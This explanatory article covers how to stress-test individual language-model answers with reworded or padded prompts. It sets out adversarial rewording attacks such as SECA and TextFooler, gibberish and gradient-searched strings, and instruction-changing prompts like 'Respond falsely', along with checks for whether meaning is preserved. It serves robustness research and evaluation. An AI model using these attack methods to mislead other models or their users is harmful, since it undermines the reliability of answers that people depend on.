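# Stress-testing individual answers with perturbations written by a language model

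## What does it mean to stress-test a single answer?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text, the prompt, one fragment (a "token") at a time. Chatbots answer questions this way, and some of their wrong answers read exactly like their right ones. Stress-testing is a way to find out how far to trust a single answer. The tester alters the prompt without affecting the correct answer, asks again, and checks whether the model's answer changes. Since about 2023, researchers have used language models to write these alterations, with a new one for each question.

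*SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) rewords the question "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" as "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" Both versions describe the same equation and have the same answer, 12, but a model that gets the first right may still get the second wrong. A rewording is an adversarial prompt if someone writes or selects it because it pushes the model towards a wrong answer.

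The tester can also leave the question alone and put a harmless sentence in front of it, such as "Many students first meet simple equations at school," which is on topic but has no bearing on p. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) built their tests this way in *Is This Your Final Answer?*. For example, they put "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. The result is a noise prompt, which should push the model neither towards the correct answer nor away from it. Both the rewording and the added sentence are perturbations.

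### Why average accuracy is not enough

Researchers usually measure a model with a benchmark, a set of questions with known answers, and report the share it gets right. If a model scores 90%, someone who gets a new answer from it can expect nine out of ten answers to similar questions to be right, but can't tell from the score whether this particular answer is.

The score also gives equal credit to right answers of very different quality. Wu and colleagues plotted each benchmark question by how often 16 models got it right and how steady their answers stayed when harmless sentences were placed before it. They labelled questions with high accuracy and low steadiness "brittle". HumanEval, a set of programming problems that looks largely solved on accuracy alone, had a long tail of brittle questions. Wu and colleagues suspect that models succeed on these by matching surface patterns, perhaps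 because the benchmark leaked into their training data, but the plot can't rule out other causes. The label is relative, because they set the cutoffs for accuracy and steadiness at the medians.

The answer can also change by chance. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce 12 on one run and 6 on the next. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At 1, the draw follows the model's probabilities, and at 0 the software always takes the most probable token.

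Random variation can look like an effect of rewording in any test that compares two answers. Suppose a model gets a question right 80% of the time, and a rewording doesn't change that rate. If we ask once with each wording, the second answer will be wrong in 20% of the runs where the first was right, and a careless tester will record a successful attack. With nine such rewordings, the chance of at least one wrong answer is $1 - 0.8^9$, or about 87%.

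There are two ways to deal with the randomness of sampled answers. Wu and colleagues drew 30 answers to the original question and 30 to its perturbed versions, at temperature 1, and compared the two collections. Their estimates stabilized after about 20 draws. Liang and colleagues worked with multiple-choice questions and used the probability that the model gave to a particular wrong option, so their search did not depend on which answer happened to be sampled. They used only 347 questions on which every model they tested gave the correct option the highest probability.

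### Target, writer and checker

A stress test involves a **target model**, which gives the answer under test, a **writer model**, which writes the perturbation, and a **checker**, which determines whether the correct answer is still the same afterwards. Liang and colleagues attacked seven target models, with GPT-4.1-Nano as the writer and GPT-4.1-Mini as the checker. To keep costs down, they used a cheap model as the writer, which their search calls constantly, and saved the more powerful one for checking the few candidates that look promising.

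One model can fill two of these roles, as GPT-4.1-Nano did when it was also the target. In *An LLM Can Fool Itself* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2023), the target wrote the perturbations used against it. The checker in that paper was a pair of automatic scores with cut-offs, so the checker doesn't have to be a model.

The checker's job is the easiest to neglect. A writer can always "break" an answer by changing the question. If 24 = 2p becomes 24 = 3p, the model's answer will change from 12 to 8, which is correct. Some researchers demand semantic equivalence, where each version of the question entails the other, and some settle for an unchanged correct answer. Without either requirement, a changed answer isn't evidence of a failure, because the model may be correctly answering a different question.

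Tests also differ in how much of a benchmark a single perturbation covers. A **sample-specific** perturbation belongs to one question. A **fixed** perturbation is one change applied to all of them. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, studied fixed ones. They left the individual questions clean and altered the instruction that came before every question in a dataset, with typos, synonyms, or a tail of irrelevant text such as "and true is true" five times over. In their notation, with $P$ the instruction, $\delta$ the change to it, and $x$ and $y$ a question and its correct answer, the attacker looks for

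$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{C}} \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathcal{L}\big[f([P+\delta,\, x]),\, y\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how wrong its answer is, $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of permitted changes, and the sum runs over the whole dataset $\mathcal{D}$. A sample-specific attack drops the sum and looks for the worst change to one $x$. As Zhu and colleagues point out, a bad instruction can spoil many answers at once, so fixed perturbations matter to anyone who deploys a model with a standing instruction. They are poorly suited to judging one answer, because the change that does the most harm across the dataset may not expose the model's weakness on a particular question.

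The other distinction, adversarial against noise, concerns what the tester is looking for. An adversarial test is a search for the worst case. One hit proves that a valid wording exists on which the model fails, and leaves open how often a real user would stumble on it. A noise test samples ordinary variation and measures how much the answers shift on the whole. It can miss a rare wording that would have broken the answer. (Usage varies here. Zhu and colleagues call all their altered instructions "adversarial prompts", including those that imitate innocent typing mistakes.)

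### From swapped words to written tests

Attacks on text models predate chatbots. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that attacks text classifiers. Its best-known target was BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers commonly trained to sort texts into categories. TextFooler deletes each word of a text in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label drops. Starting with the most influential word, it then looks up as many as 50 near-synonyms in a table of word vectors. It discards those that have the wrong part of speech or that make the sentence too different from the original, as measured by an automatic similarity score. If a remaining substitute flips the label, the program stops. Otherwise, it keeps the substitute that most lowers the correct label's probability and moves on to the next word.

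Replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" in one film review reversed a classifier's prediction. Changing about one word in six lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%.

Estimates of how many of these attacks were fair differ widely, partly because studies asked people to judge different things. In a sample of film reviews altered to attack an older classifier, human judges gave the original and altered versions the same label 92% of the time. *BERT is Robust!* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) examined four word-substitution attacks on BERT and concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks it analysed did not preserve meaning. In that study, people judged the individual substitutions, and a review can stay negative overall even when one of its words is replaced by a word with a quite different meaning.

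Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) then built a shared test set, AdvGLUE, which they presented in *Adversarial GLUE*. They applied 14 attack methods to tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding problems. They searched for most of the machine-made perturbations against BERT and its close relative RoBERTa, and kept those that worked across these models. Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining item, and it stayed in if at least four agreed and their label matched the original. ELECTRA, which they had not used to build the set, averaged 41.69 on it, against 93.16 on ordinary GLUE.

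The paper's abstract puts the share of invalid or ambiguous attacks at around 90%, but the breakdown in the paper is less severe. Before any human saw the candidates, 60% to 80% of them were dropped because they failed to work across models or changed too many words.

AdvGLUE items are sample-specific, each made for its own sentence, but they are fixed and were not made for later models. In *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran ChatGPT on the public part of the set and found it wrong on 39.9% of film-review sentences and 18.0% of question pairs. It beat every older model they tried. That result is hard to interpret because the items were selected for causing errors in BERT and RoBERTa. A newer model may no longer have those weaknesses but may have others that no item tests.

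Even early tests showed poor transfer between models. When Jin and colleagues gave two other classifiers long film reviews that had misled BERT, the classifiers still got 84% and 85% of them right. Transfer was better on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Public test sets can also end up in the training data of the models they are meant to test.

Xu and colleagues measured the difference on GPT-3.5. AdvGLUE attacks succeeded 25.51% of the time on average. Attacks from AdvGLUE++, a later set built against small open models, succeeded 6.64% of the time, and perturbations that GPT-3.5 wrote against itself succeeded 48.34% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the self-written attacks, because Xu and colleagues tried nine kinds of change per item and counted a success if any of them worked. Even so, anyone who saw only the 6.64% figure would have wrongly called the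 model robust.

Most model-written tests still relied on questions with a short list of possible answers. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) adapts the SECA search to open-ended answers, which have no fixed wrong option whose probability could be measured. In one of its two versions, a judge model instead scores each response for hallucination, and the search keeps the valid rewording with the highest score.

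### Three measures

**Attack success rate** is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong under a valid perturbation. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and 20 of those 80 answers become wrong when the questions are reworded. The rate is 20/80, or 25%. The 20 questions it originally got wrong do not count. If five of the successful rewordings turn out to have changed the correct answer, they are invalid, and the rate drops to 15/80, or about 19%.

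Not every study counts this way. The ChatGPT figures above are called "attack success rates", but they match a simple error rate over all items, whether or not the model answered the clean version correctly. For example, 39.9% is 59 of the 148 film-review sentences.

The other two measures apply to confidence scores. Any method that attaches a number between 0 and 1 to an answer, including "how steady was it under perturbation", produces such a score, and one can ask whether the number means what it appears to mean. A score is calibrated if answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. **Expected calibration error** measures the departure from that. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) gives an early version with ten bins: sort the predictions into bins by score, take the gap between average score and actual frequency in each bin, and average the gaps. *On Calibration of Modern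 Neural Networks* (2017) uses the same measure for neural networks. With $n_b$ of the $N$ answers in bin $b$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\,\big|$$

Suppose 60 answers have an average score of 0.9 and 48 of them (80%) are right, while another 40 have an average score of 0.6 and 14 of them (35%) are right. The gaps between average score and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.25. The error is the average of these gaps weighted by group size, which is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.16, where 0 would be perfect.

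A method can have a low calibration error without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. In that example, 62 of the 100 answers are right, so a method that gives every answer a score of 0.62 has a calibration error of zero. **AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, if three right answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Giving every answer the same score results in an AUROC of 0.5, as does scoring at random, on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving them all changes the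 calibration error but not AUROC.

### The usual rivals

Perturbation is not the only way to get a confidence score, and two simpler ones need neither a writer nor a checker.

**Self-consistency** is agreement among repeated answers to the same unchanged prompt. If 24 of 30 samples give the answer 12, the score is 0.8. Its weakness is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time and still score 1.0. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that most models find hard, Wu and colleagues measured an average calibration error of 0.393 for self-consistency across 16 models. Its AUROC there was still 0.792, and on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, it was 0.861. So self-consistency ranks answers rather well even where the score is a poor estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct.

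**Self-reported confidence** is the rating a model gives its own answer when prompted, here from 0 to 100. It requires the least computation of these methods, only one extra line of output, but in the same experiments it was almost useless for picking out errors. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it had a lower calibration error than self-consistency (0.191 against 0.224), but its AUROC was 0.542, where 0.5 is chance. Self-consistency is the baseline a perturbation test has to beat, and it requires only the repeated samples that a careful perturbation test needs anyway.

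## When does a changed prompt still have the same correct answer?

A perturbation test works only if the correct answer stays the same when the prompt changes. Researchers often describe a valid perturbation as "meaning-preserving", but that label covers four different conditions:

- **Surface similarity.** The two prompts share most of their words, or an automatic score rates them as close.
- **Semantic equivalence.** The two questions ask the same thing, so that each entails the other.
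- **Answer preservation.** The correct answer is the same before and after the change.
- **Neutrality.** Text added to the question gives no reason to prefer one answer over another.

The table applies them to changed versions of "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?", whose correct answer is 12. The first two versions come from Liang and colleagues.

| Changed prompt | Looks similar? | Equivalent? | Same answer? | Added text neutral? |
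|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the value of p in 24 = 3p? | Yes | No | No (8) | Nothing added |
| If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p? | No | Yes | Yes | Nothing added |
| What is 6 + 6? | No | No | Yes | Nothing added |
| Many students first meet simple equations at school. What is the value of p in 24 = 2p? | Partly | Not strictly | Yes | Yes |
| Most people say 8. What is the value of p in 24 = 2p? | Partly | Not strictly | Yes | No |

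### Similar wording, different question

Liang and colleagues modeled their problem on one from image recognition, where an attacker alters an image's pixels but keeps the result close enough to the original that a person still sees the same object. In text, even a small change can alter the correct answer. For example, "24 = 2p" and "24 = 3p" differ by one character but have different solutions. Liang and colleagues therefore require the changed prompt to be semantically equivalent to the original, whereas earlier attacks required a high similarity score.

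*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) is a dataset of 108,463 sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words, as do "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" A program made many of the pairs by swapping words or names of the same type within a sentence and keeping only results that a language model scored as natural. It made others by translating sentences into German and back. Five people then judged each pair. Most of the swaps had changed the meaning (88% of those made from Wikipedia sentences), while about 95% of the back-translations had kept it.

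Models trained on ordinary data did badly on these pairs. After training on pairs of questions from the website Quora, BERT scored over 90% on other Quora pairs but 33% on PAWS pairs from the same source. Only about a fifth of the Quora training pairs with identical words differed in meaning, so guessing that such pairs meant the same thing was usually right. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's score on PAWS pairs to 85%.

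*Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) studies the opposite case, paraphrases with few words in common. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) discarded any rewording that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, because they wanted to test more than a change of punctuation. TextFooler did the reverse and discarded candidates that were not similar enough to the original. Both rules are reasonable for their purpose, but neither establishes whether the question is still the same. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.93 between its prompt variants, well above the common threshold of 0.80, but its human raters still had to judge separately whether each pair required the same task.

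### Equivalence and answer preservation

Logicians and linguists have a way to make the difference between these two exact. In the partition theories that *Question meaning = resolution conditions* describes, a question sorts all possible worlds (all the ways things could have been) into groups. Two worlds belong to the same group if the true complete answer is the same in both. Write $a_q(w)$ for the correct answer to question $q$ in world $w$, and $w_0$ for the actual world. Then a rewording $q'$ satisfies

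$$\text{semantic equivalence if } a_{q'}(w) = a_q(w) \text{ for every } w,$$

$$\text{answer preservation if } a_{q'}(w_0) = a_q(w_0).$$

"What is the capital of France?" and "Which city hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics?" have the same answer, Paris, but they aren't equivalent because another city could have hosted the games. A model that gets the capital right and the host city wrong has a gap in its knowledge of sport, which doesn't make its answer about the capital less trustworthy.

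Answer preservation is also hard to check directly, because the tester has to know the correct answer, and someone deciding whether to trust a model's answer usually doesn't. A tester can judge whether two questions are equivalent from the questions alone, and equivalent questions always have the same correct answer.

The usual test for whether two questions are equivalent is mutual entailment, which means that any complete answer to either question also answers the other. A complete answer to "What EP did Rosalía release in 2019, and on which label?" also answers "What EP did Rosalía release in 2019?", but a complete answer to the shorter question need not name the label, so the longer question is not a fair rewording. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) rules out such cases by telling its writer model to add "no new sub-questions".

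However, mutual entailment is slightly too weak to guarantee that two prompts have the same correct answer. "What is the temperature in Celsius?" and "What is the temperature in Fahrenheit?" entail each other, since anyone who can answer one can work out the other, but when the correct answer to the first is 20, the correct answer to the second is 68.

The definition above also gives wrong results for mathematical questions. The equation 24 = 2p has the solution 12 in every possible world, so the definition would make "What is 6 + 6?" equivalent to it. Mutual entailment is an even worse test. In a partition theory, 24 = 2p and 24 = 3p trivially entail each other because neither solution ever varies, even though the solutions are different. One repair is to vary the given numbers as well as the facts. Replacing 24 with 30 changes the answer to 15 in both "24 = 2p" and "doubling the value of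 p results in 24". The same replacement gives 10 in "24 = 3p", and "6 + 6" has no 24 to replace.

Entailment also depends on what the reader already knows. In an example from *Question answering*, a paper on the logic of questions, "everyone invited is going" answers "Who is going to the party?" if both speakers know who was on the guest list. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about models, noting that "Paris is in a European country" entails "France is a European country" only for a reader who knows that Paris is in France. A writer model could turn "the capital of France" into "the capital of the country that won the 2018 men's football World Cup". The question stays the same for a reader who knows that France won, but a model that fails it may not know who won. A strict tester should therefore allow a rewording to rely on ordinary vocabulary but not on extra facts.

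### SECA's five conditions

In SECA, the attack that Liang and colleagues designed, the checker accepts a rewording only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Each question entails the other.
2. The new question adds no information beyond the original and its answer options.
3. It omits no essential information.
4. It preserves the original meaning.
5. It has the same correct answer.

These conditions overlap a good deal. "Nothing added" and "nothing essential omitted" are roughly the two directions of mutual entailment, and "preserves the original meaning" restates the aim without giving a rule. The same-answer condition is still needed to exclude the switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it isn't enough on its own, because it would allow the Olympics question.

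The "nothing added" condition also rules out changes that a check for entailment between questions can miss. If a writer puts "Most people say 8" in front of the equation, the question still asks for the same p, but the prompt contains something new. Read strictly, the condition also excludes every noise prompt. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* is more lenient about one of its attacks, which appends up to three tokens to the intact question. It counts the result as equivalent on the grounds that such a short suffix adds no assumptions and no new task.

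The list allows two kinds of rewording that strict entailment would not. A rewording may drop inessential details, such as who counted the visitors in a problem about visitor numbers. It may also add information from the answer options. If all four options are plants, "What is the wild progenitor of maize?" can become "Which wild plant is the ancestor of maize?"

The checker sees the options and the correct answer, and returns a single 0 or 1 for the whole list of conditions, so a rejection doesn't show which condition failed. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), two judge models each gave separate verdicts on whether a rewrite was equivalent to the original, preserved the constraints of the task, was natural English, and really changed the wording. Of 285 rewrites, 262 were kept. The paper's questions ask for a choice, such as what to deal with first, and equivalence still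 matters for them even though there is no single correct answer to preserve.

### Three kinds of invalid attack

Liang and colleagues use these conditions, together with a requirement that the prompt be coherent, to sort earlier attacks into three invalid classes.

Gibberish attacks insert meaningless characters, as in "What is t)(?e va%&* of p in 24 = 2p?" The equation is still readable, so the correct answer is arguably still 12, and Liang and colleagues mark the equivalence of such prompts as uncertain. Their main objection is that no real user would write this. A wrong answer would be a real error, but we would learn little from it about how the model handles ordinary questions. In practice, most gibberish attacks also fail to preserve equivalence. When Liang and colleagues ran Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which searches for harmful strings token by token, their checker rejected 96% to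 98% of its prompts.

A trivial way to make a model answer incorrectly is to tell it to, as in "Respond falsely: What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" A model that replies "8" has followed its instructions. The value of p is still 12, but the right response to the prompt has changed. A perturbation must therefore preserve the right response to the whole prompt, not just the answer to the question inside it. Prompts like this one are fair in research on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), where any wording that produces the forbidden output counts as a success.

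Meaning-shift attacks change the task. The simplest example changes the equation from 24 = 2p to 24 = 3p. A subtler one keeps 24 = 2p but asks for the value of 2p, which is 24, instead of p. Liang and colleagues also include a prompt that asks the original question and then requests a "creative response" with a brief mention of balance or symmetry. That request changes the task, but p is still 12, and a model that gave another value would be wrong. So some of the attacks they reject as not equivalent could still expose real errors.

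Invalid attacks inflate the attack success rate unless the tester removes them. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) counts a failure only if a judge finds the rewritten question equivalent to the original.

### Hard cases

Most of the difficulties come from small words and from things that a question leaves unsaid.

Swapping the arguments in a sentence can leave its meaning unchanged. For example, "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" means the same with the date at the front. Other swaps are harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues showed five people a pair of questions, one asking why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music and the other asking the reverse. Three of the five judged that the meanings differed. Both questions are about the same difference, but each asks for an explanation of a different century's music. Zhang and colleagues left such pairs out of their experiments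 and used only those on which at least four raters agreed. A tester could do the same, but would then be testing only on easy cases. The risk that a swap will change the meaning is one reason Wu and colleagues give for adding a sentence instead of rewording the question.

Negation can reverse the correct answer to a question without changing the facts. "Is the museum open on Mondays?" and "Is the museum closed on Mondays?" concern the same fact but have opposite correct answers. A tester who compares the literal answers will record a failure even when the model was right both times, so the tester has to compare what the answers mean. "Isn't the museum open on Mondays?" has the same correct answer as the first question, but the rewording isn't neutral because the questioner now seems to expect a "yes".

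A paraphrase can easily drop or change a quantifier. "Three friends each bought two tickets" means six tickets in total, but without "each" the total is probably two. "At least five" and "more than five" differ only when the number is exactly five, so a rewording that confuses them may change the answer to some questions but not others.

Some testers use mechanical rules for numbers and units. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) instructs its writer model to keep every number and not to add or remove units, entities or constraints. A program then checks that both versions contain the same numbers. This check would catch 24 = 3p. It would miss a swap of the numbers in "317 visitors came today and 295 came yesterday", which turns an increase of 22 into a decrease. Taken literally, it would also reject the "doubling" version of 24 = 2p, which replaces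 the digit 2 with a word.

Replacing a year with a relative time makes the correct answer depend on when someone asks the question. In 2026, "What EP did Rosalía release in 2019?" has the same answer as "What EP did Rosalía release seven years ago?" In 2027, the answers differ because "seven years ago" refers to 2020. A model without access to today's date can't determine which year the second question refers to.

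A question with a false presupposition has no ordinary answer to preserve. "In what year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" assumes a prize that she never won. *What is a Question?* follows the physicist Richard Cox in treating a question as the set of statements that answer it, and counts it as a "real question" only if one of them is true. This question isn't real by that standard, but the best response is still to point out the mistake. That response stays the best one if the question is reworded as "Did Marie Curie win a third Nobel Prize, and if so, when?", but the new wording no longer assumes that she won it. A model could answer the first version wrongly and the second correctly without being inconsistent about the facts. Faghih and colleagues address this by instructing their writer model to preserve the original's assumptions as well as its intent.

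Ambiguous questions have more than one correct answer. "How many people live in New York?" could be about the city or the state. If a writer model changes "New York" to "New York City", it adds information, and a model that first gave the state's population can now correctly give a different number. The tester can keep the ambiguity in both versions and accept either reading, or drop the question. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) screens out such questions for one of its experiments, using a prompt that asks for "N/A" if a yes-or-no question looks controversial or ambiguous.

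In a multiple-choice test, whether two wordings of a question have the same correct answer partly depends on the options. If the options are cheetah, ostrich, horse and greyhound, "Which animal is the fastest?" and "Which animal runs the fastest?" both have the answer "cheetah". If a peregrine falcon replaces the horse, the answer to the first question becomes the falcon, which dives faster than any cheetah runs, but the answer to the second is still "cheetah". A rewording can also keep the same answer but make it easier to spot. "Which wild grass is the ancestor of maize?" still has the answer "teosinte", but the word "grass" lets a model rule out every option that isn't a grass.

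The SECA search produced borderline cases from the maize question. One candidate was "What ancient vegetation is acknowledged as the most significant progenitor of contemporary maize?" It omits "wild" and adds "ancient", although teosinte still grows in Mexico, and "most significant" implies that maize had several ancestors. Another replaces "maize" with "corn", which is fine in American English, but in Britain "corn" can mean other cereals. Teosinte remains the best answer in all of these cases, so I would count them as answer-preserving, but several fail a strict reading of SECA's conditions.

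### Can added context be neutral?

An added sentence can leave the correct answer unchanged and still push the model towards a wrong one. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, one prompt asks how many months a US senator served before he died, then adds the sentence '"Five" is true.' The addition doesn't change the historical answer, but it clearly isn't harmless. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) does this more subtly, with long distracting documents that are required to leave the correct answer "exactly the same" but may echo typical pitfalls and near-miss reasoning. These documents meet the answer-preservation condition but are meant to fail the neutrality condition. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) measures misleading context, which is incorrect, separately from distracting context, which is only irrelevant.

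Wu and colleagues call a sentence content-neutral if it does not "reveal, support, contradict, or otherwise change the correct answer". They tell their writer model to produce a sentence of 5 to 15 words that neither entails nor contradicts the question's main claim and uses different names and numbers. For the Rosalía question, the model wrote "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career."

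Avoiding entailment and contradiction is not enough. In *Questions and dependency in intuitionistic logic* (2017), a statement entails a question if it provides enough information to resolve it. "Sydney is Australia's largest city" is true, does not resolve "What is the capital of Australia?", and does not contradict the correct answer, Canberra. But a reader who isn't sure of the capital may well take it as a hint.

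Probability gives a stricter definition. For a sentence $s$ and two possible answers $a$ and $b$, Bayes' rule says

$$\frac{P(a \mid s)}{P(b \mid s)} = \frac{P(a)}{P(b)} \times \frac{P(s \mid a)}{P(s \mid b)}$$

The sentence is neutral if the last ratio is 1 for every pair of answers, which means that reading it does not change the odds. *PACE* (2026) comes close to requiring this in its instructions for writing distractors, which may look relevant but must be "evidentially weak" and must not help a model decide. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) tries to make added sentences neutral by restricting their wording. Each one must include a marker such as "another" or "elsewhere" to separate it from the problem, and must not contain any numbers.

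Adding text with a neutral tone to a prompt can change the correct answer. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) surrounded clearly positive or negative texts with other texts of neutral sentiment and asked models to classify the sentiment. With 300 tokens of this padding, accuracy fell from 100% to 84% for one model and to 45% for another. The sample was small, but the drop makes sense because neutral text is evidence for "neutral" when that is a possible answer. The same experiments also used office boilerplate, which has no such connection to the question.

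A more general objection is that perhaps no added sentence leaves the odds of each answer exactly unchanged. A language model computes its answer from the whole prompt, and in the human writing it learned from, a sentence just before a question is usually relevant to it, so all context is evidence for the model. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) supports this objection. Encyclopedia text unrelated to the task lowered accuracy on one set of questions about images from 86.1% to 78.0% and flipped 16.6% of the answers. A simple correction, fitted on separate examples, brought accuracy back to 84.6% and reduced flips to 6.1%, which suggests that much of the effect was a general bias towards certain answers.

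I think a sentence's neutrality should not depend on how the model under test reacts to it. If a sentence counted as neutral only when the model ignored it, no model could fail the test. The standard has to be how much the sentence should change a competent reader's mind, which is very little if the sentence is well chosen. A sentence that slightly favors one answer can overturn only a close decision. Suppose a sentence multiplies the odds of Canberra against Sydney by 0.6. A reader who started at 55 to 45 ends at 33 to 45 and switches to Sydney. A reader who started at 99 to 1 ends at about 59 to 1 and still answers Canberra. So even an imperfectly neutral sentence can separate firm answers from shaky ones, if it favors one answer only slightly.

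To check whether the added sentences made questions easier or harder, Wu and colleagues compared how many high-school statistics questions 26 models answered correctly with and without them. The differences centered near zero for every model, so the sentences did not systematically help or hurt. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't prove that each sentence was neutral. Sentences that gave away the answer to half of the questions and misled on the other half could produce the same average. Anyone testing a single answer therefore has to read the sentences added to that question, or use enough different ones that no single hint decides the result.

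## How is preserved meaning checked, and how often do the checks fail?

There are hundreds or thousands of rewordings to check against these conditions, too many for people to read, so most studies automate the checks and have people review a sample. The automatic methods range from counting changed words, which takes almost no computation, to having another language model judge whether the meaning is the same. All of them miss some rewordings that change the question's meaning.

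### Counting words and comparing vectors

The easiest check to run measures the share of words that differ. Xu and colleagues allowed at most 15% when their writer model introduced typos or changed single words. "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" has ten words if the equals sign counts as one, so changing "2p" to "3p" alters 10% of them and passes. The fair version that begins "If doubling the value of p" alters far more than 15% and fails. Xu and colleagues dropped the limit for whole-sentence rewrites, which left only a second score to catch errors in them.

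Counting characters has the same weakness. Zhu and colleagues allowed up to 30 insertions, deletions and substitutions per prompt in one of their typo attacks, but four substitutions are enough to turn "positive" into "negative". An exact rule can do better on a narrow target, as the number check in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* does. If a paraphrase fails that check, the writer model generates another until one passes.

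Xu and colleagues' second score was BERTScore, which compares words by meaning instead of spelling. A neural network turns each token of both texts into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding words. The method then pairs each token with its closest counterpart in the other text. Closeness here is cosine similarity, $\cos(u,v) = u \cdot v / (\lVert u\rVert \lVert v\rVert)$, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. For an original with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and a rewording with tokens $x'_1,\dots,x'_n$,

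$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\max_j \cos(x_i, x'_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\max_i \cos(x_i, x'_j), \qquad \text{BERTScore} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Because the score is an average, changing one decisive word may lower it only slightly. If nine of the ten words in the equation question match almost perfectly and "2p" and "3p" have a similarity of only 0.5, the score is still about 0.95. Xu and colleagues found that on one task their attacks succeeded about 48% of the time even with a cutoff of 0.95, and took this as a sign of high fidelity. But it shows only that the attacks changed little, and a small change can still alter the meaning.

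The usual cutoff was the average BERTScore of the AdvGLUE items for the same task, because those items had already been carefully filtered. This cutoff rejects many of the AdvGLUE items themselves, and it doesn't show how many unfair rewordings score above it. The filter did catch gross failures. When prompted with five examples in the form "original -> altered", Llama-2-7B tended to return two sentences joined by an arrow, and these rarely passed.

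A sentence embedding represents a whole text as a single vector, so two prompts can be compared by the cosine similarity of their vectors. Zhu and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.8 or 0.84, depending on the attack. But a single wrong word in a long instruction barely changes the vector, and one of the resulting prompts told a mathematics teacher to "calculate the address" to a problem instead of "the answer".

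### Entailment models and judge models

An entailment model reads two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second. Faghih and colleagues ran one in both directions and kept a paraphrase only if the probability was at least 0.75 each way. Checking that the original implies the paraphrase catches additions, such as the extra request for Rosalía's record label.

Even a perfect entailment model would accept the switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and real ones make other errors too. They are trained mostly on statements, which can be true or false, but questions are neither. They can also learn to treat sentences that share words as having the same meaning, as BERT did before it was trained on PAWS.

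A judge model applies written criteria and returns a verdict. In Faghih and colleagues' pipeline, GPT-4.1-mini judged each paraphrase before the entailment model did. GPT-4.1-mini had also written the paraphrases, so if it misinterpreted a question when rewording it, it might make the same mistake when judging. The entailment model came from a different family, so its check was more independent.

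*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* studies models that answer from a supplied document. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, works from criteria close to SECA's but somewhat looser, since a rewording may add information if it is important and contradicts nothing. The paper prints nine successful attacks, and at least four of them ask for something different from the original:

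| Original question asks for | Rewording asks for | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The "total number of shares" of a company | The "total number per share" | A count became a meaningless ratio |
| The "initial suspected cause" of an earthquake | The "leading theory" about its cause | Suspicion had moved to a different fault in the meantime |
| The competitors of Hercules Capital | Companies that compete with it "and belong to the same industry" | A new condition, and the document lists types of competitor instead of named companies |
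| The best description of a disease in Tasmanian devils | The classification that best fits "an organism" that causes tumors | The subject is no longer the disease |

In the first three cases, the target model replied that it could not answer from the document, which is a reasonable reply to the altered question, but the study counted it as a failure. The first case is especially odd because the judge's instructions warn against confusing different kinds of quantity, such as percentage shares and ratios.

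A fifth example comes from the attack that leaves the question intact and adds up to three tokens. In this case, it added only the letter "A" after the question about the earthquake. The target, a small Llama model, continued as if it were completing a multiple-choice list, inventing options B, C and D and then picking D. The letter adds no facts, but it suggests a different answer format.

### Fluent is not the same as faithful

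Many studies also report perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens,

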